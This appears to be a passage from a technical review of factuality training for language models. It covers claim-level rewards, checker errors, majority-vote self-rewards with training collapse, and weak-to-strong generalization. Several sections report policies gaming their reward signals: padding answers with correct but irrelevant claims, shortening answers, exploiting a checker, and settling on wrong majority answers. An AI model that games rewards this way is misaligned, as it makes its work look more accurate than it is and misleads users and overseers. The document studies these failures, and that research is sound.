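A policy can raise its precision by adding correct but irrelevant statements. In an early run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the policy answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

They measured the effect by changing the reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

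| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding the number of supported claims made responses look more accurate and more detailed, but less useful. Adding a relevance term to the reward fixed the loss of usefulness while lowering precision by less than two points. The original 8B model judged relevance by comparing each response with its own, so this part of the supervision came from a model no stronger than the one being trained.

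The untrained model also padded its answers with irrelevant claims. When Amatya and colleagues filtered such claims out of the count, precision on biographies fell by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 points for the one trained with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward. On general instructions, the trained model lost more, 15.3 points compared with 12.7. The filter's removals were unreliable, however. Human annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

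Another proposed repair is to charge for every claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed cost, ε, so that an accepted claim earns 1 − ε and a rejected one earns −ε. How well this works depends on the labeler. A claim with probability p of being true has an expected reward of

pt + (1 − p)f − ε = f + Jp − ε

where t and f are the labeler's true and false acceptance rates. Making the claim therefore pays whenever p is greater than (ε − f)/J. With a perfect labeler, a cost of 0.5 discourages any claim that is more likely false than true. With the inexpensive checkers' rates (t = 0.89, f = 0.33), the same cost would reward any claim with more than a 30% chance of being true. The cost would have to rise to 0.61 to restore the intended threshold, and below 0.33 even a claim that is certainly false would pay.

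Training a model to avoid unsupported claims can also make it say too little. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B only when a labeler found no unsupported sentence in a response. The share of fully grounded responses rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but the average number of claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average fell from 19.4 to 8.6.

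They addressed this with a checklist for each question, listing the points a good answer should cover. Rewarding only the checklist had the opposite effect from rewarding only grounding. Qwen3-4B made 36.0 claims per response, but only 9.7% of its responses were fully grounded. Rewarding grounding, coverage and relevance together produced 24.9 claims per response, with 27.3% of responses fully grounded. Both figures were better than the untrained model's, but the share of fully grounded responses was well below the 41.2% from rewarding grounding alone.

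The checklists came from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are far stronger than the policy. A weaker labeler might be able to check the claims a policy makes without knowing what an answer has left out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) partly avoids this problem by building its checklist from verified facts that the original model already expresses. Such a list can discourage the policy from withholding what it knows, but it can't supply facts that neither model knows.

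### Wrong or missing evidence

The source used to check claims can affect a score more than the training method does. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

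In their audit, most of VeriScore's errors were false rejections. Where the two annotators agreed, 97% of the claims it accepted were supported, but only 65% of those it rejected were unsupported. Because the sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, these figures imply that VeriScore accepts roughly 73% of supported claims and about 4% of unsupported ones. The inexpensive document checkers had the opposite weakness, accepting 89% of supported claims and 33% of unsupported ones. A search-based labeler can evidently reject supported claims because the search didn't return the right page, even if it judges the pages it retrieves accurately.

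Retrieving more passages helps a little. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of passages from five to ten, their 7B checker's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.34. Chen, Asai and colleagues instead rejected a response only if a document contradicted it. This rule avoids penalizing the policy for missing evidence, but it also lets through invented details that no document mentions. When they applied the same rule to each claim separately, the policy exploited it by making correct but less relevant statements.

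### How false rejections add up

A labeler that rarely rejects a true claim can still have a high chance of rejecting at least one claim in a fully correct response. If it accepts each true claim with probability t and its errors are independent, it rejects at least one of n true claims with probability 1 − tⁿ.

| Claims in a fully correct response | 5% false rejection rate | 11% false rejection rate |
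|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 44% |
| 10 | 40% | 69% |
| 20 | 64% | 90% |

The second column of percentages uses the false rejection rate of the inexpensive checkers on LLM-AggreFact.

False rejections matter most when a single one cancels the whole reward. At a 5% false rejection rate, a correct five-claim response earns the reward 77% of the time, and a correct 20-claim response only 36%. The policy would learn to write less even if everything it wrote were true. False rejections may therefore explain part of the shrinkage Wang and colleagues observed, although a policy can also shorten its responses to avoid real errors.

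The training signal also gets weaker as responses get longer. A fully correct response with n claims passes with probability tⁿ, and one with a single false claim passes with probability tⁿ⁻¹f, so the difference is tⁿ⁻¹J. If t is 0.95 and f is 0.30, the difference is 0.65 for one claim but only 0.25 for 20. Counting rejected claims, as RLAIF-V does, avoids this loss because false rejections affect responses of similar length about equally.

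A single verdict on the whole response doesn't multiply errors in this way. This may be one reason Chen, Asai and colleagues' policy kept nearly all its correct claims. The result also depended on a KL penalty that held the policy near its starting point. When the penalty was too weak, the policy wrote short, uninformative responses.

Another fix is to reject a claim only if two labelers both reject it. If each wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and their errors are independent, both wrongly reject the same claim 0.25% of the time, and the chance of at least one false rejection among 20 true claims falls from 64% to 5%. However, more false claims get through. If each labeler accepts 30% of false claims, at least one of the two accepts 51%, and J falls from 0.65 to 0.49. In practice, labelers share some of their errors, so both effects should be smaller. GauntletScore counts evidence against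 a claim only when two of its models agree. On the 2,992-claim sample, it accepted 82.5% of supported claims and caught 77.5% of unsupported ones, while the frontier model alone accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%.

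## Using a model's agreement with itself as feedback

Without a document, search result or second model to check against, a developer can still test whether a model's outputs agree with each other. One method compares the model's long description of an image with its short yes-or-no answers about the same image. Another samples many answers to one question and treats the most common answer as true. Neither method can catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

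### Long descriptions and short answers

In RLAIF-V's self-labeling run, a model checked its own descriptions claim by claim. Han and colleagues built a method around this idea. The policy generates three descriptions of an image, and a program extracts the objects each one mentions. The program then prompts the policy with a question about each object, such as "Is there a knife in the image?" As in RLAIF-V, DPO then trains the policy to prefer the description with fewer "no" answers.

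The researchers added questions about images to cover attributes and relations. The policy first describes what is relevant to the question and then answers it, because a direct answer contains too few claims to check. When the policy skipped the description, training lowered its F1 on AMBER's yes-or-no questions from 77.7 to 72.3. An outside model, GPT-4, split these longer responses into claims, but only the policy judged whether the claims were true.

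The method depends on the short answers being reliable. Han and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand for each of two models. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

| Kind of claim | "No" was correct | "Yes" was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% |
| Attributes | 80% | 82% |
| Relations | 77% | 74% |

The six percentages come from 100 questions in total, so each is based on about 17 on average. If 16 of 17 answers were correct, the 95% interval would run from 73% to 99%. But the training results do support the ranking. When Han and colleagues also counted rejected attributes and relations in image descriptions, the trained policy hallucinated in 15.2% of its descriptions, compared with 12.5% when they counted only objects.

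They trained four models with this method. The table shows results before and after training.

| Policy | Descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) | Responses with a hallucination (MMHal-Bench) | Yes-or-no questions answered correctly (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 36.4% → 10.3% | 51.0% → 44.8% | 72.0% → 80.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 49.5% → 32.4% | 43.8% → 36.5% | 76.5% → 81.7% |
| LLaVA-LLaMA3 8B | 30.3% → 23.5% | 49.0% → 43.8% | 78.2% → 79.8% |
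| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 26.6% → 25.2% | 39.6% → 36.5% | 80.6% → 84.7% |

The table gives LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate before training as 36.4%, but Han and colleagues report 29.4% in their tests of individual components. The gain is large even from the lower figure. The trained model still mentioned 50.2% of the annotated objects, compared with 51.4% before training. But Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the four models, hardly improved at describing images. One possible reason is that newer models are more confident and rarely answer "no" about their own claims, as Wang and Lai found with Qwen3-VL.

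For LLaVA-1.5, self-feedback worked better on objects than feedback from RLAIF-V's 34-billion-parameter labeler. The self-feedback policy hallucinated in 10.3% of its AMBER descriptions, compared with 16.4% for the RLAIF-V policy. RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench, which covers more kinds of claims, with a hallucination rate of 32.3% compared with 44.8% for self-feedback.

The improvement on yes-or-no questions is harder to interpret. All of AMBER's questions about whether an object exists concern objects that are absent, so a model can score higher simply by saying "no" more often. The questions about attributes and relations include true statements as well, and the published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to work out J for LLaVA-1.5:

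| Statements about | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.93 → 0.77 | 0.49 → 0.24 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| Relations | 0.84 → 0.49 | 0.40 → 0.13 | 0.44 → 0.36 |

Training made the model more likely to answer "no" to statements about both attributes and relations. It became better at checking attributes but worse at checking relations, where it now rejected about half of the true statements. If this model labeled its own responses in a second round, it would penalize many correct relations.

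A policy can also lack an ability that a check requires, such as reading a sign, in which case asking it a short question doesn't help. In an example from Han and colleagues, a parking meter charges $4 an hour, but LLaVA-1.5 read the price as $4.20 before training and $7.23 afterwards.

### Looking for answers that recur

Sampling many answers began as a way to detect errors. SelfCheckGPT, introduced in 2023, compares each sentence of a response with other responses to the same prompt, on the assumption that invented details will vary. *Semantic entropy*, from the same year, measures how much the meaning of the answers varies:

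1. The model answers one question several times.
2. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, so "Leeds" and "the city of Leeds" count as one.
3. With pᵢ as the share of answers in group i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If seven of ten answers mean Leeds, two mean York and one means Hull, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten mean Leeds, it is zero. A high value means the model may be guessing.

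*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* was an early use of this signal in training. It tested one method based on reference texts and another that needed no source. The second method turned each claim into a question, sampled the model's answers, and preferred responses whose claims received the most consistent answers.

Agreement can't reveal an error that the model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors where a model gave the same wrong answer by default and in 15 further samples. They tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. The table gives the range of scores for three detectors. A score is the probability that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

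| Detector | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The failure of semantic entropy almost follows from its definition. Errors that the model repeats across samples have an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary a little, so the detector often rates the errors as safer. The other two detectors also got worse, which is more informative because neither compares samples.

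Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. As a policy improves, repeated errors may therefore make up a growing share of its remaining mistakes, and feedback based on agreement treats these as true.

### Rewarding the majority answer

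Majority voting turns agreement into a reward. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and used the most common answer as the label. Each response received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the label and 0 otherwise. They then trained the model on half of the responses using GRPO.

On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's answers varied widely, and the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total. When the label was wrong, most wrong answers still didn't match it, so they correctly received no reward.

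The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The model's answers to these problems were right only 12.9% of the time before training, so a labeler that rejected everything would have been about 87% accurate. J gives a clearer picture. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, exactly one answer is correct, and the majority is wrong:

| Pattern of answers | Match the wrong majority | Other wrong answers | Reward accuracy | J |
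|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 2 | 7 | 70% | −0.22 |
| One popular misconception | 7 | 2 | 20% | −0.78 |
| Yes-or-no question | 9 | 0 | 0% | −1 |

In these cases, the vote always rejects the correct answer, so J is negative even when 70% of the rewards are accurate. Fewer rewards are wrong when the errors are scattered, but a popular misconception makes most of the wrong answers the same. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer matches the wrong majority, so every reward is incorrect.

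Results on multiple-choice questions fit this pattern. Across six models, Zuo and colleagues found gains of 7.0 to 40.3 points on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with a few answer options each, the change ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. GPQA also requires more specialized knowledge, so the answer format may not be the only reason for the difference.

When the majority answer to a question is wrong, training pushes the model toward that answer, so accurate rewards for scattered answers can't fully explain why training works. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 83.4% of the MATH-500 problems correctly in single attempts, while a majority vote over 64 answers from the untrained model was right on only 66.4%. The trained model therefore outperformed the vote that provided its original labels, although part of the gain may have come from test problems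 it had seen before.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain the improvement by looking at a whole batch of questions. Each training step adds up the changes computed from all the questions and applies the total to one shared set of weights. At typical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The outcome depends on whether the mistakes on different questions push the weights in the same direction.

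In a simplified example, a batch has 256 questions, 77 of them with wrong labels, and each question pushes the model with a strength of one unit. If the errors push in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows with the square root of their number, reaching about 9 units here. A shared correct signal grows in proportion to the number of questions, so it quickly becomes much larger. But if the errors all push in the same direction, their combined effect is 77 units, and a larger batch doesn't reduce their share of the total.

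Wilson and colleagues computed the updates that majority labels and correct labels would produce from the same responses to math questions. Across five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two expected updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

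The pattern of label errors mattered more than their number. Randomly inverting up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of the update unchanged, but inverting the same share systematically, by targeting the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, changed it. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail in the same way when a model has widely held misconceptions. They also found that training on correct labels still produced better final results than training on votes.

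This explanation is less encouraging for facts than for mathematics. A better way of solving equations helps with many problems, but learning one author's birthplace doesn't help a model learn another's. Factual training can still teach a general habit, such as saying "I don't know" when answers vary. That fits Yue and Vance's finding that models trained on their own votes gave more reliable single answers but were, on average, no better than the vote.

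### From improvement to collapse

Over a long training run, voting tends to make the policy more certain of the answers it already prefers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that a fully optimized update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three updates. The formula is the same whether the answer is true or false. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also concludes that the most likely answer becomes certain even if it is wrong.

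The derivation treats each question separately and assumes that its majority answer never changes. In practice, He and colleagues found that training often helped before it did harm. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and at first rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the correct one. Later, accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Even the most stable settings collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

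A likely reason is that training makes the model's answers less varied. Wrong labels do little harm when answers vary, because few wrong answers match them. As the answers become more uniform, more of the wrong ones match the label and are rewarded. Once all the answers to a question agree, they are all rewarded, even if they are wrong. A policy that answered "0" to every question would therefore receive the full reward.

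How soon this happens depends on the model. In the same study, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps, and Qwen2.5-1.5B within about 200. For a version of the Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards stayed accurate throughout. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that Qwen models could learn from self-generated rewards in mathematics and science but not on unfamiliar graph problems, while Llama models failed in all three areas. First training a small Llama model on written-out reasoning made these rewards useful, but training it on final solutions alone did not.

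A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at many individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem while three models trained repeatedly on the same test sets. The models got worse at 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The gains came mostly from problems the model could already solve some of the time.

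The weaker model, Llama, suffered most of the damage. Only 0.8% of MATH-500 problems got worse for Qwen3-4B, whose majority answer was usually correct from the start. On problems that Llama eventually lost or never solved, the correct answer won 58% of the early votes but almost none by the final third of training. Lin, Kuai and colleagues found that the majority answer usually changed often before settling on a wrong one, so they reduced or skipped updates when they saw frequent changes. Together with other safeguards, this cut the share of problems that got worse for Llama from 60.2% to 28.0%.

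He and colleagues found that training on very few problems prevented a general collapse. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while those with 512 or more collapsed. In one run, almost all of the 32 majority labels were wrong, and the model settled on those wrong answers, but it still improved on two other tests. Correct labels can't have caused that improvement, since there were almost none. Training probably brought out abilities the model already had, as with the random rewards described earlier.

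These results are compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong votes cancel out, because that finding concerns single updates, not a whole training run. Wilson and colleagues also used larger batches, with 256 questions per step, and estimated for one model that the shared correct signal begins to dominate at around 40 to 50. The dataset-size tests by He and colleagues used 32 questions per step, so the errors may have canceled less completely.

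### What a little outside checking restores

A developer can delay collapse without outside information. *Co-rewarding* (2025) adds votes on a rephrased version of each question, so that an answer has to stay the same when the wording changes. In its experiments, the accuracy of these votes stayed stable while the accuracy of ordinary majority votes fell sharply. But a model can repeat a misconception when a question is rephrased, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that such methods can't correct an answer that the model consistently gets wrong.

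Outside checks can correct it, even if they are sparse or unreliable. Gupta and Joshi describe three approaches:

- *Proof checking.* One system accepted a majority answer only if a computer could verify a formal proof of it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the results nearly matched training on correct answers (35.40 compared with 35.56 in one case).
- *A few correct labels.* Buying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label. Labeling a random 20% did not.
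- *An unreliable tool.* One study used a checking tool whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving approved answers more weight in the vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers that the tool rejected made results worse.

The tool's approvals can be useful evidence even though most of them were wrong in the third result. Suppose only 10% of the answers to a difficult question are correct, but 30% of the approved answers are. Approval then nearly quadruples the odds that an answer is right. The tool is still too unreliable to decide alone, since it may also reject the few correct answers.

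He and colleagues tested a different remedy, in which the model checks each solution instead of taking a vote. The task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, a puzzle that is much easier to check than to solve. The share of accurate rewards fell at about 200 steps, apparently because the policy was exploiting the checker, but then recovered while the solutions kept improving. The instruction-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

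Factual claims can rarely be checked so easily, and none of these rescue experiments trained a policy on them. The closest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who used a second model to detect repeated errors. In cases where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. Other pairs of models may share more of their errors.

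The second model helped even when it was smaller than the first. A classifier that used Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity to detect that model's repeated errors on science questions scored 0.825. Adding a classifier that used the activity of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score to 0.845, and using the 70-billion-parameter Llama instead raised it to 0.879. The smaller Llama's classifier scored slightly lower than Qwen's by itself (0.813), but it still added information that Qwen's lacked. Training the classifiers required questions with known answers, so this method also depends on some outside labels.

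## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

In most of the methods so far, a labeler judges what the policy writes. A weaker model can instead label a fixed set of examples, such as by marking claims true or false, and a stronger model can learn to predict those labels. In this setting, known as weak-to-strong generalization, the stronger model, called the *student*, often becomes more accurate than the labels it learned from.

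### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, introduced the experiment in December 2023 to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a small model on a task using correct labels. This model becomes the labeler.
2. The labeler labels new examples, usually with a probability, such as a 0.7 chance that an answer is right.
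3. The researchers train a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
4. They train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

The result is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − labeler's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − labeler's accuracy)

If the labeler is 60% accurate, the student reaches 72%, and the same model trained on correct labels reaches 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. A student that is only as accurate as its labeler has a PGR of 0.

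Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker model in nearly every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets with yes-or-no labels | Above 20% even with very weak labelers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
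| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest labelers, and sometimes above 40% when labeler and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The last task, reward modeling, gave the most discouraging result for training a better judge from a weaker one. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent this kind of comparison clearly. When they first trained the student on the conversations without their ratings, PGR improved by roughly 10 to 20%.

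Increasing model size in smaller steps helped on chess. A small model labeled training data for a slightly larger one, which then labeled data for the next. This helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training pushes the student toward every label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues therefore added a *confidence loss*, which mixes the student's own verdict into the target it is trained to match:

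target = (1 − α) × label + α × student's verdict

The verdict is the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α is usually 0.5. Suppose the labeler gives a claim a 0.7 chance of being true and the student gives it 0.2. The student's verdict is 0, so the target is 0.35 instead of 0.7, and training favors "false". Even if the labeler were certain the claim was true, the target would be only 0.5, so a label the student disagrees with can make the student less sure but can't by itself reverse the verdict.

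With the weakest labeler and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did little or made results worse when the two models were close in ability. The method preserves the student's mistakes as much as its correct beliefs, so it makes sense only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the labeler.

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the labeler and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat the labeler on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. On four others, every model scored almost perfectly.

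Most of EleutherAI's attempts to improve on plain training failed. Training a fresh copy of the student on the trained student's labels brought no consistent gain. Removing the 10% of labels that conflicted most with the student's internal representations gave worse results than plain training. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This is roughly consistent with the original results, where the confidence loss had little effect for models of about these sizes.

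### Why a student can be more accurate than its labels

One explanation is that the student can't reproduce the labeler's mistakes without also getting similar examples wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with a crude labeler for movie reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible" and negative if "incredible" appears less often. Otherwise, it gives no label.

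A student that only counts words could match these labels perfectly by looking for the same two words, and would learn nothing else. But one that represents the meaning of a review will treat paraphrases alike. Suppose the labeler marks a glowing review negative because it calls the villain "horrible". Many similar reviews praise the film without that word, or use "incredible" instead, and the labeler never marks those negative. To match the one wrong label, this student would have to treat the review differently from others that mean nearly the same thing.

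Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan turn this into a condition. Let α now be the labeler's error rate on one class of examples, and let c measure how closely the correctly labeled examples are connected to the wrongly labeled ones through paraphrases. If the student gives the same answer to all paraphrases of an example, then under some further conditions

student's error rate ≤ student's disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

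The student is therefore certain to be more accurate than the labels if it disagrees with fewer than 1.5cα of them. The researchers tested this by training a simple classifier on a pretrained model's text representations. They could only estimate c, but the condition correctly separated the two classes.

| Reviews that are really | Labeler's error | Estimated c | Disagreement limit (1.5cα) | Student's disagreement | Student's error |
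|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 14% | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 25% | 29% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the labeler's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. On reviews that the labeler had left unlabeled, the student had error rates of 16% and 29% for the two classes. A student can therefore learn something about the cases that a labeler skips when unsure.

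Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the improvement to how badly the student fits its labels. They study tasks with numerical answers and measure error by the average squared difference. Their main result is

student's error ≤ labeler's error − student's misfit with the labels

For example, if the labeler's error is 0.30 and the student's predictions differ from the labels by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The proof is geometric. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set. The labeler's function may lie outside this set, and training finds the point in the set closest to it. If the correct function is in the set, moving from the labeler's function to that closest point reduces the squared distance to the correct function by at least the squared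 distance moved.

The result requires that the student be able to represent the correct answer and that training find the best available fit. Charikar and colleagues show that small violations of these two conditions add only small error terms. The convexity condition holds when training changes only the last layer of a network, but not generally when it changes the whole model.

The rule doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no labels, where misfit alone doesn't guarantee that the student improves on its labels. The student is more accurate than its labels only if it disagrees with more wrong labels than right ones. On the positive movie reviews, the student disagreed with 29% of the labels and still did no better than the labeler.

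### What the student must already have learned

Both theories depend on the student already having useful representations of the task, and Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence that it does. Before training the student, they used correct labels to train a simple classifier on its internal activity, and the classifier was 72% accurate. After the student had trained on weak labels, the same kind of classifier was 78% accurate. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The weak labels had apparently made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's internal activity, even though many of the labels were wrong.

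Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested when this ability appears during pretraining. They took 471 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B and trained a classifier on top of each one to predict which responses people or an AI judge had preferred as more helpful or less harmful. The training labels came from a 1-billion-parameter model of the same family.

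The earliest snapshots, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did worse than their labeler. Later snapshots overtook it, and then the improvement leveled off. The best predictor of success was how well a simple classifier could already read the preference from the snapshot's internal activity. The model's general pretraining loss was less informative. The study didn't test facts, but it suggests that a weak labeler can still fail to teach a large model about a subject the large model has barely encountered.

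### When the student copies mistakes

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students agreed with the labeler more often than the labeler was right, so they must have copied some of its errors. The copying began before they had finished one pass through the training data. Stopping earlier would have improved the results considerably, but the researchers needed correct labels to find the best stopping point. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

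Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, explain why a student model may first correct its labeler's mistakes and later copy them. In their mathematical model, each image contains an easy clue (such as a dog's face), a hard clue (such as its tail), or both. The labeler can use only the easy clue, so it has to guess when an image shows only a tail. When both clues appear, the label is usually right, so the student can learn from these images that a tail indicates a dog, and then recognize dogs that the labeler misses. With plenty of data, the student can reach almost perfect accuracy while still disagreeing with many labels. If training continues until the student matches every label, its accuracy falls back to near the labeler's.

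A student is most likely to copy the labeler's mistakes when they follow a pattern it can also recognize. Suppose a labeler marks 1,000 claims and gets 200 wrong, all of them popular misconceptions that it marks as true. A student that learns to predict whether a claim is true will match 800 labels, while one that learns to predict whether most people believe the claim could match all 1,000. Further training then favors the wrong rule, and more labels of the same kind won't help. If the 200 errors were scattered at random, no simple rule would predict them.

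Whether the student learns to answer truthfully or to imitate its labeler depends partly on which is easier for it. EleutherAI compares this to having a strong prior belief in the truth, which the labels have to overcome. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may find imitation easy, because they will have read enough human writing to predict very well what people will believe. The GPT-4 models had no comparable practice in imitating small language models, so these experiments may understate how much of a problem imitation will be with human labelers.

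### What weak labels can teach about facts

A student can learn from weak labels what kind of judgment to make, then use its own knowledge to make it. Suppose a student has enough information to judge 90 out of 100 claims correctly and has none about the other 10. If it learns from a 65%-accurate labeler that its task is to accept true claims, it could get about 95 right, 90 from its own knowledge and about 5 by guessing. But it can't learn which of the last 10 are true from labels on other claims. If the labeler mislabels one of those 10, the student has no information that contradicts the label and may memorize it.

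*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports results that fit this description. The student was Qwen-14B, and the labelers were GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. The three tasks were SciQ, which asks whether a proposed answer to a science question is right; BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension; and CosmosQA, which combines reading with common sense. All figures are accuracy.

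| Task | Labeler | Labeler's accuracy | Student, plain training | Student, confidence loss | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 93.4% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 89.9% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 89.7% |
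| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 89.7% |

On SciQ, where half of the proposed answers are correct, GPT-2 had a J of 0.29, but a student trained on its labels reached 0.56, or 0.64 with the confidence loss. The student must have acquired much of the science before this training, since GPT-2's labels could not have supplied it.

GPT-2's labels were about as accurate on BoolQ as on SciQ, but the student gained only 1 point from them, and it did worse than GPT-2 when trained with the confidence loss. A labeler's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how useful its labels will be. Perhaps GPT-2 relied on superficial features of the passages that the student also found easy to learn. Whatever the reason, a document checker trained on a much weaker model's labels could have the same problem.

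In these tasks the student only judges answers, so they measure how reliably it checks. None of the experiments trained a student to write factual paragraphs or counted its hallucinations, so they don't show whether a student that checks better would also write more accurately. Unlike the TruthfulQA benchmark, the tasks also don't concentrate on popular misconceptions, so they provide little evidence about the case where the student is most likely to copy the weaker model's errors.

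### Using only some of the labels

If the student already knows an answer, a weak label can only do harm. Lang, Huang and Li therefore trained the student to estimate its chance of answering each question correctly. When the estimate was above 80%, they used the student's own answer as the label. Otherwise they used the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. The student was almost certain it could correctly judge whether "cancer" is the disease caused by unregulated cell division, but it gave itself only a 13% chance of correctly judging whether "acid snow" is the product of nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolving in rain.

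With GPT-2 as the labeler, this method reached 83.3% on SciQ and 68.6% on BoolQ, the best results of any method tested. But training the student to estimate whether it would answer correctly required a separate set of science questions with correct answers, and that extra training helped by itself. With Qwen-1.8B as the labeler, plain training gave 88.1% on SciQ, adding the extra training without selecting any labels gave 90.0%, and the full method gave 90.6%. After learning to make these estimates on science questions, the student also could not tell which grade-school math problems it would get right.

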